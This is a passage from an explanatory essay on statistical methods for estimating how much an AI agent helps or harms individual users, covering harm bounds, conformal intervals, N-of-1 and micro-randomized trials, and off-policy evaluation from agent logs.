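| Do badly with it | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

If it harms as many as possible, they divide like this:

| | Do well without it | Do badly without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do well with it | 10 | 50 | 60 |
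| Do badly with it | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Both tables have the same totals, and a trial of any size can measure only the totals. The trial doesn't test whether everyone who does badly with the agent would have done well without it. If that seems far-fetched, it is because of a judgment about how agents work.

If a share p of people do well with the agent and a share q do well without it, the share harmed is at least q − p (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of q and 1 − p. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) credit this kind of bound to the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who published it in 1935. They cite Fan and Park (2010) and Kallus among those who have applied it to treatments.

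Kallus shows that recorded traits can tighten the bounds. Suppose half of the users travel often, and 90% of these do well with the agent but only 40% without it. Of the others, 30% do well with it and 60% without it. The overall figures are still 60% and 50%. Among frequent travellers, the agent harms between 0% and 10%. Among the others, it harms at least 30%, because the share doing well falls by that much, and at most 60%. Averaging the two groups narrows the range for the share harmed from 0–40% to 15–35%, so the company now knows that the agent harms some users even though its average effect is positive.

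Kallus applied the method to a French experiment in which unemployed people received standard benefits, public job counselling or private job counselling. The outcome was whether they found work within six months. Moving people from private to public counselling had a slightly positive average effect. The lower bound on the share harmed by the move was zero when calculated without people's traits, but above zero with them, even after allowing for chance. So some people must have needed private rather than public counselling to find work in that time. The traits were not very informative, however, and the bounds stayed wide.

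Even tight bounds don't identify who is harmed. In the travel example, the company should stop offering the agent to people who seldom travel, since on average they do worse with it. But up to 30% of them might do well only with the agent. Kallus also proves that data can determine the exact share harmed only if, for nearly every combination of traits, the outcome under one of the two options is certain, which is true of few tasks that people give to an agent.

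### Adding data on what people choose for themselves

Self-selection biases a comparison of users with non-users, but it can also help narrow these bounds. *Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) combines a randomized trial with data on people who choose for themselves. When people choose, they act on things that no analyst has recorded, such as how well they cope with paperwork, and these may also affect how they would do with the agent.

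Suppose the company lets another group of similar people decide whether to use the agent. Half use it and half decline, and 80% of each half do well. So 80% do well when everyone can choose, but only 60% do when everyone has the agent. People who would choose the agent get the same result in both cases, so the 20-point drop must come from people who would decline it. At least 20% of all people therefore do well without the agent and badly with it. The upper bound is still 40%.

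Sometimes the bounds shrink to a single number. In Mueller and Pearl's main example, a drug raises recovery from 21% to 49% in a randomized trial, for both men and women. The same figures fit both case A, in which the treatment harmed nobody, and case B, in which it harmed 210 patients in 1,000. When patients choose for themselves, 70% of men and 70% of women take the drug. Among men, 70% recover whether or not they take it. Among women, only 27% of those who take it recover, compared with 70% of those who don't.

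Consider 1,000 men. If they choose for themselves, 700 take the drug and 490 of these recover. The trial shows that if all 1,000 took it, the total would still be 490, so none of the 300 who would have avoided the drug recover when they take it. Left untreated, 210 of those 300 recover, so the drug harms 210 men. The trial also shows that if none of the 1,000 took the drug, only 210 would recover. The avoiders account for all 210, so the 490 who chose the drug and recovered would not have recovered without it. The same reasoning for women shows that the drug helps 279 in 1,000 and harms none. Men match case B and women match case A, although we could not tell them apart from the trial alone.

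The calculation assumes that the trial and the free-choice data cover the same kind of people, that everyone in the trial follows their assignment, and that each person gets the same result from the agent whether they chose it or a coin flip assigned it. Mueller and Pearl call this last condition consistency. Consistency is doubtful for agents, because someone who wanted one may set it up more carefully and check its work more often than someone who was told to use it.

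Some violations of these assumptions would show up in the data. If 45% of all people choose the agent and do well, at least 45% should do well when everybody has it. If the trial finds only 38%, and chance cannot explain the gap, at least one assumption must be false. Mueller and Pearl also give a test of the claim that an agent harms nobody. If that is true, the average effect equals the share of people helped, and the result under free choice must lie between the two trial results. In the example above, the result under free choice was 80%, outside the range from 50% to 60%, so the agent must harm some people. A result inside the range would not prove that it harms nobody.

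Dawid and Senn reply that trials and surveys almost never draw on the same kind of people, and that even the two parts of the arthritis trial did not. They add that the bounds meet at a single number only when one result is certain for each type of person, "a most unusual state of affairs". In the example, this means that no man who would avoid the drug ever recovers if he takes it.

They also point to a simpler solution, asking people what they would choose. Of the men who want the drug, 70% recover with it and none without it. For the men who don't want it, the figures are reversed. Giving each man what he wants would raise recovery to 70%, compared with 49% if all of them take the drug. Before assigning the agent at random, a company could likewise ask everyone in a trial whether they would choose it, and then treat the answer as one more trait. This needs no second group of people, and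 the advice for Eli would then depend on whether he wants the agent.

The dispute took a new turn in November 2026 with Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*. They allow for outcomes that remain partly a matter of chance even when someone knows all of their causes. For a trial with the same 49% and 21%, they invented free-choice data in which 70% take the drug, 40% of the takers recover, and 47% of the avoiders recover. They then calculated how far the bounds on harm shrink as they add data and assumptions:

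| What the analyst uses | Share harmed |
|---|---|
| The trial alone | 0% to 21% |
| The trial and the free-choice data | 0% to 16% |
| Both, assuming the drug lowers nobody's chance of recovery | 0% to 11.5% |
| Both, assuming the drug harms nobody | 0% |

A drug can lower nobody's chance of recovery and still harm up to 11.5% of people, because Watson and Beckers count bad luck as harm. Suppose an agent doesn't change anyone's chance of doing well, which is 50% with or without it, and the two outcomes are independent, like separate coin flips. Then 25% of people do badly with the agent but would have done well without it, and this definition counts them as harmed. A report that "up to 25% of users would have done better without the agent" could therefore describe an agent that changes nobody's chances.

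Wide bounds may still be enough to make a decision. The doctor described earlier treats only if benefit is more than three times as likely as harm. Since the probability of benefit is always 28 points higher than that of harm, the doctor treats if harm is below 14%. An upper bound on harm of 21% or 16% is too high to decide this, but 11.5% is low enough. Dawid and Senn used an example with a bound of 12% to show that such data leave the share harmed uncertain. Watson and Beckers point out that 12% is low enough for this doctor to treat. In both examples, though, comparing 49% with 21% leads to the same decision.

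### A range for one person's effect

When the outcome is a dollar amount, the estimate should be a range of possible effects. Lei and Candès calculate this range with conformal inference, which sets the width based on how far off similar ranges were for other people.

Suppose Ana took part in a randomized trial and got the agent. To estimate a range for what she would have spent without it, the analyst randomly splits the users who didn't get the agent into two sets. The analyst uses the first set to fit a model that predicts a low and a high figure for each person's spending from their traits. The analyst then applies the model to the second set and measures how far each person's actual spending fell outside the predicted range, counting the distance as negative if it fell inside. If the second set has 99 people, the analyst takes the 90th smallest distance and widens every range by that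 amount at both ends.

If the model predicts $8,900 to $10,300 for Ana and the adjustment is $200, the range becomes $8,700 to $10,500. She spent $9,400, so the agent's effect lies between a saving of $1,100 and a loss of $700. In a properly run randomized trial, at least 90% of such ranges contain the true value on average, even if the model is poor, though a poor model usually makes the ranges wider.

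For Eli, who has not used the agent, both outcomes are unknown. The analyst can calculate a 95% range for each and combine their extremes. If he would spend between $8,000 and $10,400 with the agent and between $8,200 and $10,700 without it, the effect lies between a saving of $2,700 and a loss of $2,200, which is too wide a range to help him much in deciding whether to use it.

Lei and Candès also describe a shortcut, for which they offer no guarantee, that uses the ranges for people in the trial to predict a range for a newcomer. *Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects* (Tao, Zhou and Yang, 2026) gives an example in which the shortcut's 90% range contains the true effect only 75.5% of the time, however much data the analyst has. A newcomer's effect is less certain because neither outcome is known, while one of the two is known for each person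 in the trial.

### Why 90% does not mean 90% for Ana

The 90% guarantee is an average over people. Suppose 80% of users have regular spending habits and 20% spend erratically. If the method gives correct ranges for 97% of the regular spenders and 62% of the erratic ones, then 90% of all the ranges are correct, but an erratic spender has a 38% chance of getting a wrong one.

*Localized conformal inference for individual treatment effects* (Delbianco and Tohmé, 2026) found gaps of this size in simulations. One method's 90% intervals contained the true effect for 94.5% of people overall but for only 62.3% of the worst-served tenth. For Lei and Candès's method, the figures were 87.3% and 57.9%. The methods did worst for people whose effects varied most, and these people may most need a personal estimate.

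Delbianco and Tohmé improve on this by giving more weight to people who resemble the person being assessed. In the simulations, this raised the figure for the worst-served tenth to 98% without making the ranges much longer, but 4.7% of the ranges were infinitely wide and so gave no information about those people. To get a finite 90% range for one of the two outcomes, the analyst needs the equivalent of at least nine closely similar people who had that option. On a standard benchmark with few similar people, the method went back to weighting everyone equally.

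Even this gives an average over people who resemble Ana. *On the relationship between prediction intervals, tests of sharp nulls and inference* (2025) illustrates what can go wrong with an example of one treated person. Her untreated outcome follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the treatment doubles it. A valid 95% interval for the effect runs from 1.96 below her observed outcome to 1.96 above it. This interval always contains the effect if the effect is between −1.96 and +1.96, and never if it is larger in either direction, so the 5% of people for whom it fails are exactly those with the largest effects.

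Analysts of non-experimental data usually assume that recorded traits explain who gets a treatment, and that everyone had some chance of getting either option. Tao and colleagues prove that, on those assumptions alone, any method that guarantees 90% coverage for individual effects must produce ranges that are infinitely wide on average. A company that assigns its agent by coin flip has an advantage because it knows each person's chance of getting the agent, and Lei and Candès's guarantee uses that knowledge. With data on people who chose for themselves, the analyst has to estimate those chances. *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) adds that unrecorded differences between users and non-users often undermine studies that use such data.

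*Cross-World Assumption and Refining Prediction Intervals for Individual Treatment Effects* (2025) proposes narrowing the range for one person by assuming how that person's two outcomes are related. Suppose that, among people with Eli's traits, spending follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1,000, both with and without the agent. If the two amounts are unrelated, a 90% range for his effect extends about $2,300 on either side of the subgroup average. If their correlation is 0.9, it extends only about $740. With the perfect correlation that Neyman recommended assuming, the range would have zero width. A high correlation is plausible because people with expensive tastes have them with or without an agent, but no trial can measure it. Any company that reports a narrow range for one user should therefore report the correlation it assumed.

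### How much effects vary in practice

The average effect would be enough to estimate the effect on one person if AI helped everyone equally, but the evidence suggests that it doesn't. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews a field study of 5,172 customer-support workers who got an AI assistant. Productivity rose by 15% on average, but most of the gain went to less experienced and less skilled workers, and the quality of the most experienced workers' output sometimes fell. The same worker also gained more on relatively rare problems than on familiar ones. Among doctors using AI to write their notes, those who had been slowest at it saved the most time.

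A company should not assume that a subgroup result from one kind of work applies to another. The customer-support results make experience look useful for predicting who will benefit, but in the Kenyan trial described earlier, business owners who had been doing well gained from AI advice, and those who had been doing badly lost. This might be because a customer-support assistant can pass on what good workers already say, while a business owner has to judge which advice to follow, though neither study proves it.

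Estimates for single people are even less certain. In late 2025, METR ran a trial in which software developers did some tasks with AI and others without it, in random order. METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had also taken part in its earlier study, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. With ranges this wide, the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. METR also thinks the gains may be much higher among the developers and tasks missing from the trial.

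In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) looked for differences between individual developers in the same data and found a speedup of 6% overall and 25% for the developer with the highest estimate. Before each task, developers had predicted how long it would take with and without AI. When they expected AI to save at least an hour, the estimated speedup was 12%, compared with 5% for other tasks. TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after some experimentation, partly because it made the difference larger. TFD did not calculate margins of error for any of these figures.

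The 25% figure is easy to misread. Suppose fifty developers all had a true speedup of 7%, and the estimate for each was typically off by 8 points. The highest estimate would then be about 25%, even though all fifty had gained equally. TFD used a statistical model that pulls each developer's estimate towards the average, which reduces this problem. But how far it should pull them depends on how much developers really differ, which is hard to estimate from noisy data. To find out whether AI makes that developer 25% faster, METR would need to randomize many more of the same developer's tasks.

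## Using the person as their own comparison

In medicine, an N-of-1 trial compares treatments in one person, who switches repeatedly between them in random order. Ana could likewise use her agent in some weeks and manage alone in others. The weeks without the agent would show roughly what the other weeks would have been like without it.

Each week still has only one outcome, so the trial can't show what the agent did for Ana in the week she moved house. It estimates the average effect over her weeks, which is usually what she needs to decide whether to keep the agent. Daza and Schneider (2023), in *Model-Twin Randomization (MoTR)*, describe all the periods of one person's life in which a treatment might matter as a "population of yourself", from which a trial takes a sample.

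### From one asthma patient to a method

Doctors have long tried drugs on patients to see what happens. In *Determining Optimal Therapy* (1986), Guyatt, Sackett and colleagues considered this practice too open to bias and proposed randomized trials in individual patients. *The history and development of N of 1 trials* (Mirza, Punja and colleagues, 2017) describes their first case, a man with badly controlled asthma who was taking the drug theophylline. He alternated between theophylline and a placebo in pairs of periods, without knowing which was which, and kept a diary of his symptoms. He was much worse on theophylline, and he stopped after two pairs because the answer seemed obvious to him. Even if the drug had made no difference, both pairs would have favoured the placebo one time in four, so the size of the difference and his lasting improvement without the drug are better evidence than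 the agreement between the two pairs.

Guyatt's group at McMaster University in Canada then ran such trials for other doctors' patients and completed 57 within two years. According to Mirza and colleagues, 88% of the trials produced a definite answer, and 39% of the physicians changed their treatment plans. The service closed anyway as interest faded. Pharmacists found matching placebos laborious to prepare, and doctors had little time for the questionnaires.

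Ana could follow the same steps. She chooses one outcome in advance, the hours she spends each week on bills, bookings and email, including checking the agent's work. She divides the calendar into pairs of weeks and flips a coin at the start of each pair to decide which week she will use the agent. At the end, for each pair, she subtracts the hours in the week with the agent from the hours in the week without it, then averages the differences across all pairs.

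The order of weeks with and without the agent matters because people change over time. Suppose the agent has no effect, but Ana is getting quicker and needs 10, 9.5, 9 and 8.5 hours in four successive weeks. If she spends two weeks without the agent and then two with it, it appears to save an hour a week. If she alternates, starting without it, it appears to save half an hour. The error disappears if she has the agent only in the two middle weeks. *Digital N-of-1 Trials and their Application in Experimental Physiology* (Konigorski, Ried-Larsen and Schmid, 2024) discusses all 16 possible orders for four periods and explains that trends are less of a problem in longer trials. Choosing the order by coin flips makes such errors cancel on average, and pairing keeps them small by comparing neighbouring weeks.

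### Ana's twenty weeks

Ana completes ten pairs. She spends 1.5 hours less on average in the weeks with the agent, and the difference has a standard deviation of 3 hours across pairs. The standard error is 3 ÷ √10, or about 0.95 hours. With so few pairs, a 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors in each direction, which gives about −0.6 to 3.6 hours for the time saved. After twenty weeks, Ana still can't rule out that the agent makes her spend half an hour more each week.

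To have an 80% chance of detecting a true saving of 1.5 hours, she would need roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 3² ÷ 1.5² = 31 pairs

plus about two more because she must estimate the standard deviation from the same data. That makes 33 pairs, or 66 weeks. With ten pairs, her chance was only about 29%.

Switching every day instead of every week may not help. Each working day brings only a fifth of the weekly saving, so if days vary independently, Ana needs about 157 pairs of days, or 63 weeks. Daily switching helps if something like a deadline makes a whole week busy, because it affects both days in a pair. If such week-long effects account for half of the variance in the weekly differences, daily switching shortens the trial to about 31 weeks.

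Ana can also learn from other people's trials. Konigorski and colleagues recommend combining them, which makes it possible to measure how much the agent's true effect differs between people, which an ordinary randomized trial cannot do. Suppose 200 users each complete the same trial as Ana, and their estimated savings have a variance of 1.9. Chance error accounts for about 0.9 of this (0.95²), leaving a variance of 1.0 for the true effects, or a standard deviation of one hour.

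If these users save half an hour a week on average, the best estimate for Ana weights her own result at 53% (1.0 ÷ 1.9) and the group average at 47%. The estimate is about one hour a week, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 2.4 hours. The chance that the agent saves her time is roughly 93%, which would be enough for many people to keep it. The calculation treats Ana as a random member of the group, so it would mislead her if her work were very different from theirs.

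### Effects that outlast the week

Carryover occurs when an effect of one period lasts into the next. Suppose Ana's paperwork takes 10 hours in an ordinary week without an agent. The agent saves her 3 hours in the week she uses it, but leaves mistakes that take her 2 hours to fix the following week. If she alternates, she spends 7 hours in weeks with the agent and 12 in weeks without it, so the agent seems to save 5 hours. If she used it every week, she would spend 9 hours and save only 1 hour.

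The usual remedy in medicine is a washout, a gap between periods that gives the last treatment time to wear off. When a gap without treatment would harm the patient, researchers can keep treating but disregard the first measurements in each period. Ana could similarly ignore her hours on Mondays and Tuesdays. But if she fixes last week's mistakes on those days, the trial now shows a saving of 3 hours, still three times the true figure. A drug's lingering effect is usually a nuisance in a trial, but the time spent repairing an agent's mistakes is part of what Ana wants to measure. It would be better to count the time for each repair in the week the agent made the mistake.

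Carryover can also make an agent look worse than it is. An email filter that the agent sets up in one week keeps working in the next, so the weeks without the agent benefit from it too. Ana may also put off work because she knows the agent is coming back. Suppose she moves an hour's work from each week without the agent to the following week, when it takes half an hour. Her recorded time falls from 10 hours to 9 in the weeks without the agent and rises from 7 to 7.5 in the weeks with it, so the apparent saving is 1.5 hours instead of 3.

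As in the uplift trials, Ana will know when she has AI, so her expectations become part of the measured effect. A company could avoid this only if it compared two versions of an agent and didn't tell her which one she had.

### Statins and the effect of taking a tablet

The SAMSON trial shows how large the effect of expectations can be. Howard, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial*, recruited 60 people who had stopped taking statins, which lower cholesterol, because they found the side effects intolerable. Each person received twelve bottles, one per month, in random order. Four contained a statin, four contained identical placebo tablets and four were empty. Participants rated their symptoms from 0 to 100 every day in a phone app.

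The average symptom score was 8.0 in months without tablets, 15.4 in placebo months and 16.3 in statin months. Taking either tablet made people feel worse, with no reliable difference between the statin and the placebo. The increase on the placebo was about 90% of the increase on the statin, or (15.4 − 8.0) ÷ (16.3 − 8.0). Researchers call this a nocebo effect, in which people feel worse because they expect to. Without the months with empty bottles, nobody could have told whether taking tablets caused these symptoms or people had them all the time.

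These patients had already tested statins on themselves by stopping and restarting them, and had reached the wrong conclusion. Howard, Wood and Francis (2022) explain how this happens in *Why Do I Get Side Effects?* People stop a drug when they feel worst, and would probably have improved anyway. They restart it when they feel well, and can then only get worse. Someone who starts using an agent in an overwhelming month and stops in a quiet one can make the same mistake, because the month after either is likely to be more ordinary.

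Six months after the trial, 30 of the 60 participants were taking statins again, including ten who had stopped taking tablets early in at least one month of the trial because of their symptoms. Howard and colleagues credit the personal results that each participant received. That is plausible, since none of them had intended to restart, but the trial had no comparison group receiving ordinary care, and some might have changed their minds without the trial.

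The researchers had planned to calculate the 90% figure separately for each person, but this failed because some participants had about as many symptoms on statins as on nothing, so the calculation divided by a number close to zero. Someone who scores 10 on nothing, 14 on placebo and 10.5 on statins gets a figure of 800%. The original method gave an overall ratio of 2.2, with a 95% interval from −62.3 to 66.7. A company that compared an agent with a plain reminder app and with nothing would have the same problem if it tried to tell each user what share of their saving came from the AI, because the answer would be meaningless for users who save almost nothing.

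### Whether personal trials change what people do

An accurate personal result is of little use if people ignore it. In *Effect of Mobile Device–Supported Single-Patient Multi-crossover Trials*, Kravitz, Schmid and colleagues report PREEMPT, a test of whether N-of-1 trials improve the treatment of chronic muscle and joint pain. They randomly assigned 215 patients in northern California, 108 to run their own trials with a phone app and 107 to usual care. Patients in the app group chose two treatments with their clinicians, such as a painkiller and massage, and the app prompted them to switch. After six months, pain interfered slightly less with their lives than in the usual-care group, by 1.36 points on a scale from 41 to 78. The 95% interval ran from a benefit of 2.91 points to a disadvantage of 0.19, so there may have been a small benefit or none. Patients in the app group did report taking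 a larger part in decisions about their medication.

The personal trials lasted only 4 to 12 weeks, and most were inconclusive. In a follow-up of 87 patients, *Chronic pain treatment preferences change following participation in N-of-1 trials* (Kravitz, Marois and colleagues, 2021) reports a statistically reliable difference in pain for only 24%. Patients with inconclusive results usually had a definite preference anyway. Three people got a reliable result that contradicted their original preference, and none switched to the better treatment. Three people is a very small sample, but most people also kept their preferences under looser definitions of a clear result.

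*A scoping review of randomized trials assessing the impact of n-of-1 trials* (Samuel, Wootton and colleagues, 2022) found twelve studies that compared N-of-1 trials with other care, eight of them with published results. Only one showed a significant benefit in its main outcome, and it had not truly randomized its patients. Most of the studies were too small to detect modest benefits, but a company that offers personal trials still shouldn't assume they will improve its users' decisions.

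### Randomizing each action

A person who can't spare 66 weeks can ask a narrower question, such as whether one kind of action helps. Micro-randomized trials randomize each prompt or action, so one person can provide hundreds or thousands of comparisons. *Sample Size Calculations for Micro-randomized Trials in mHealth* (2015) proposed the design for health apps. HeartSteps, a 42-day trial with 37 adults, used it to test suggestions to go for a walk. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* describes how the app randomized whether to send a suggestion, up to five times a day, and sent none if the person was unavailable, for instance because they were already walking. That allows at most 7,770 randomizations in total. *Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity* reports that a suggestion raised the average step count by 24%, but that the effect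 varied over the trial and people complied mainly at the beginning.

Such a trial estimates what statisticians call an excursion effect. *Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes* (2025) defines it as the expected difference in a near-term outcome between delivering and withholding the treatment, given the person's availability and recent history. That history includes earlier prompts, and a fifth suggestion in one day may do less than the same suggestion after a quiet week.

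Ana's agent could test its email drafts this way. Suppose she answers 600 emails in a month, and a coin flip decides whether the agent drafts each reply. She takes 4 minutes on average with a draft and 5 without, with a standard deviation of 6 minutes in both cases. The standard error of the difference is 6 × √(1/300 + 1/300), or 0.49 minutes. The 95% interval for the time saved therefore runs from just above zero to nearly 2 minutes per email, so one month is just enough to show that the drafts save her time.

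At one minute saved per email, drafts would save Ana ten hours a month on 600 emails. The trial doesn't establish this, because if she never had drafts, she might write shorter replies or keep a set of standard ones. She also can't use the trial to judge the agent's bookings and payments.

Researchers have begun to use the design with language models. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) describes a study in which 93 people enrolled and 54 actively participated. Each day for 28 days, the study randomly assigned each participant one of five systems, which produced a message encouraging exercise. The five included a language model alone, a learning algorithm alone and a combination of the two. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026) describes a 28-day study with much the same design, in which each of five approaches had a 20% chance of being selected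 every day. Like PULSE, both studies compare systems only with each other, because participants got a message whichever system was selected. On average, a participant would get only five or six messages from each system, too few to show which one suits that person.

### Whether an agent has really learned about its user

Some agents learn when to act for each person, and they can appear to have learned more about that person than they have. Suppose after three months, Ana's agent sends almost all her bill reminders in the morning. It may have learned that she responds better then. Or she may have happened to pay promptly after two morning reminders early on, and the agent then sent too few in the evening to correct its mistake.

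*Did We Personalize?* (Ghosh et al., 2023) describes a test for this. The analyst defines a pattern that would look like personalization, such as the algorithm favouring mornings on at least 90% of days, and counts the users who show it. The analyst then uses the data to build a simulation in which reminders work equally well at both times of day, and runs the same learning algorithm in it many times. Suppose 30 of 100 real users show the pattern. If nearly all the simulations produce between 8 and 18 such users, the algorithm has probably found real differences. If 30 is a typical result in the simulations, the real count could be due to chance.

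Analysts can also apply the test to one person. If Ana's pattern appears in 40% of simulations in which the time of day makes no difference, it is poor evidence that morning reminders suit her. Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the method on data from a HeartSteps trial that used a learning algorithm. A pattern that passes the test might still not benefit Ana, since fixed reminders at noon might have worked just as well.

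### Experimenting on oneself

The software developer Mike Judge tested AI coding tools on himself in 2025. He estimated how long each task would take by hand, flipped a coin to decide whether to use AI, and then timed the work. Kling, in *AI and Software Productivity*, quotes his conclusion that six weeks of data showed nothing statistically significant and that he would need another four months to learn whether AI made him faster or slower. His median slowdown with AI was 21%, according to the excerpt in jmason.ie's *Where's the Shovelware?* (2025). Because he made his estimates first, the coin flip could not influence them. Carryover is harder to avoid. If AI writes code that is difficult to understand, it may slow down a later task that the developer has to do by hand. The tools he tested are also old by now.

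Apps can take over the randomization and the arithmetic. *Self-E*, by Daskalova, Kyi and colleagues, describes an app that tells its users each day whether to do something, such as meditate, and then estimates the effect. In one example, after eight days of data, the app reports that morning meditation raises energy by 0.8 points with a likelihood of 73%, which leaves about one chance in four that it doesn't help. Some users found it hard to follow the app's instructions or trust its results because they already had firm ideas about what was healthy. People also give up. Only 1 of 13 participants completed the rigid schedule of QuantifyMe, an earlier app that the paper mentions.

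Shorter trials are easier to finish but produce less data. In *Factors Associated With Trial Completion and Adherence in App-Based N-of-1 Trials*, Bobe, Buros and colleagues planned a study of caffeine and the supplement L-theanine, assuming that 30% of participants would finish a five-day trial and only 10% a 27-day one. Their app counts a result as meaningful if any of three mental tests shows an effect at the 80% confidence level. If the tests were independent, a substance with no effect would pass 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). A user who tracks an agent's effect on time, money and mistakes also risks mistaking chance for an effect unless they choose the main outcome in advance.

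### Personal records without a coin flip

Most people will never randomize their weeks, but many have long records of what they did before and after they got an agent. Suppose Ana's weekly paperwork fell steadily from 10 hours to 8 over the 40 weeks before she got an agent, and averaged 6.5 hours over the next 40. Comparing the two averages suggests the agent saved her 2.5 hours a week. But if the earlier trend had continued without the agent, she would have averaged about 7 hours, so the agent saved her only half an hour. If her hours would have levelled off at 8, it saved her 1.5. We can't tell from the records which would have happened.

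More elaborate models can include other causes. Daza and Schneider propose building a model that predicts a person's outcome from the treatment, earlier outcomes and whatever else the records contain, then using it to simulate an N-of-1 trial with the treatment assigned at random in each period. They applied this method to 222 days of one author's Fitbit data on sleep and steps. Random assignment in the simulation can't correct for causes that the model leaves out. If Ana uses her agent mostly in busy weeks and her records don't show how busy she was, the simulation will make the agent look worse than it is.

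Even a long, detailed record may not show whether an agent helped or harmed someone. *Can I Trust My Body?* (2026) follows one person's use of ChatGPT for panic attacks over three years and classifies 792 of its replies. It draws no conclusion about whether ChatGPT made the person better, because ChatGPT's effects can't be separated from those of other care.

### Taking a chatbot away for two weeks

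*How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases*, a University of Calgary study, takes chatbots away from people who already use them. Over about two weeks, participants go through four phases: normal use, a block on their computers that they can bypass, a full block, and normal use again. They answer questions three times a day and visit a laboratory five times for thinking tasks, while sensors measure brain activity, heart activity, breathing and pupil size. Recruitment has closed, but the university's description gives no results.

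Restoring access makes this study stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison. If stress rises when the block begins and falls when it ends, a steady trend over the two weeks can't explain both changes. But the description doesn't mention randomizing the order, so stress from an exam in the middle of the study could look like an effect of the block. People may also do better on the later laboratory tasks because of practice.

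A few days without a chatbot also differ from a life without one. Someone who suddenly loses access has no other routine ready, and may have lost some skill or persistence through using AI. But if they know access will return, they can put off difficult work. The study can measure the effect of interrupting AI use, which could be larger or smaller than the effect of having AI at all.

### Where the method fits

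Mirza and colleagues recommend N-of-1 trials for treatments that start and stop working quickly, and Konigorski and colleagues say the trials are easiest to interpret when the condition is chronic and stable. For agents, this favours recurring tasks, such as sorting email, ordering groceries or fixing small software faults. If an agent sells Ana's house, she has no second sale to compare with the first. If it moves her to a two-year phone contract, she is still in the contract after she switches the agent off the following week.

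Ana's life must also stay roughly the same. If she changes jobs halfway through a pair of weeks, that pair compares two different workloads, and she may have to discard it. If she changes jobs between pairs, each comparison is still fair, but the average covers two jobs and may not describe the one she has now.

The agent also has to stay the same throughout, which may be the hardest condition to meet. A company could reasonably keep one version running for a month-long comparison, such as the one of email drafts. For the full 66-week trial, Ana would have to go without more than a year of improvements, and the company might no longer offer the agent she had tested by the time she had her answer.

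## Logging and rerunning what the agent did

Ana's agent can repeat a piece of work, even though she cannot relive the week in which it was done. An agent decides what to do from inputs that a computer can store exactly, such as its instructions, the messages so far and the results from each website it has used. Engineers can restore those inputs, change one thing and let the agent decide again, which nobody can do with a patient who has already taken a drug. On this view, engineers can experiment on the agent's part in Ana's story even after the event.

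### What to record

An agent's ordinary history lists what it did. For a comparison, the company must also record what else the agent could have done when it acted. Suppose Ana's agent buys her a $240 flight. If the log includes the other flights on sale at that moment, including one at $215 with a long stopover, we know what the alternative would have cost. The company can't find this out the next day because the fares have changed by then.

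The log should also include the probability of each option the agent could have chosen. Language models generate words partly at random, so an agent that bought the $240 flight might have bought the $215 one on another try. With those probabilities, an analyst can use one agent's records to estimate how a different agent would have done.

A company can also run a rival agent, or last year's version, in the background. It gets the same inputs, and the log records its choices, but it can't act on them. Suppose Ana's agent makes 400 purchases in a year and the older version would have made the same choice in 370 of them. Any difference in spending must come from the other 30, and the log may have both prices for each. If the newer agent paid $310 less in total on those 30, that is a reasonable first estimate of what the upgrade saved her. The estimate is incomplete because the older version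 always starts from the situation the newer one created. If it had booked a different hotel in March, it might have faced different choices in April, which the log doesn't record.

### Ghost ads

For users in a holdout, it helps to record the moments when the agent would have acted. The idea comes from online advertising, where most people in an experiment may never see the ad being tested. Comparing everyone in the two groups is fair, but people who would not have seen the ad in either group only add noise. The advertising platform knows who saw the ad in the treatment group, and *Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2016) describes how to identify who would have seen it in the control group. Platforms choose ads by auction, so for each control user the platform runs a second, simulated auction that includes the ad, and records each time it would have won. The user sees whichever ad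 wins the real auction.

Advertisers used to solve this problem by showing the control group a charity ad. This costs money, and it fails when software picks the viewers most likely to respond to each ad, because the people who respond to a charity ad differ from those who respond to an ad for shoes.

Suppose an agent disputes incorrect bills, and each month it saves $40 each for the 5% of users who have one. The company has 10,000 users with the agent and 10,000 without it, and monthly spending has a standard deviation of $300. Averaged over everyone, the saving is $2 with a standard error of $4.24, so the company would probably miss it. If the company also checks the bills of users without the agent, and logs the disputes it would have started without starting them, it can compare 500 users with 500 counterparts. The saving is then $40 with a standard error of $19, which is about enough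 to detect.

An agent's plans don't always go through. Ana might refuse to approve a dispute, for example, while people in the holdout are never asked. Advertising platforms have the same problem when a website can reject the ad they suggest. Johnson and colleagues run the simulated auction for both groups, log each time the simulation selects the ad, and compare all the flagged users in the two groups, including those whose website then rejected it. They tested this on Google's display network with ads for a sports retailer, aimed at people who had already looked at its products. They found that the ads raised sales by 10.8%, even though many of these people might have bought something anyway.

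With agents, the company can safely match only the first such moment. Once the agent has disputed a bill, its user may have a different supplier, and later disputes no longer have a counterpart in the holdout. So the company should count everything that happens from the first planned action onward. The result is still an average, but it covers people who were in the same situation as Ana when her agent stepped in.

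### Judging one agent from another's records

If an agent varies what it does, its records can also show how a different way of acting would have turned out. Researchers call a rule for choosing actions a policy, and they call estimating one policy from another's records off-policy evaluation. The standard formula, known as inverse propensity weighting, is the average over all logged decisions of

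r × π(a|x) ÷ p(a|x)

Here x is the situation, a is the action the agent took and r is the result, such as dollars saved. The probability that the agent would take action a in situation x is p(a|x), and π(a|x) is the same probability under the policy being judged. If the agent had a 0.2 probability of taking an action that the policy being judged always takes, the result is counted five times (1 ÷ 0.2), because for each time the agent took that action, it did something else on an average of four similar occasions. Results of actions that the policy being judged would never take get zero weight.

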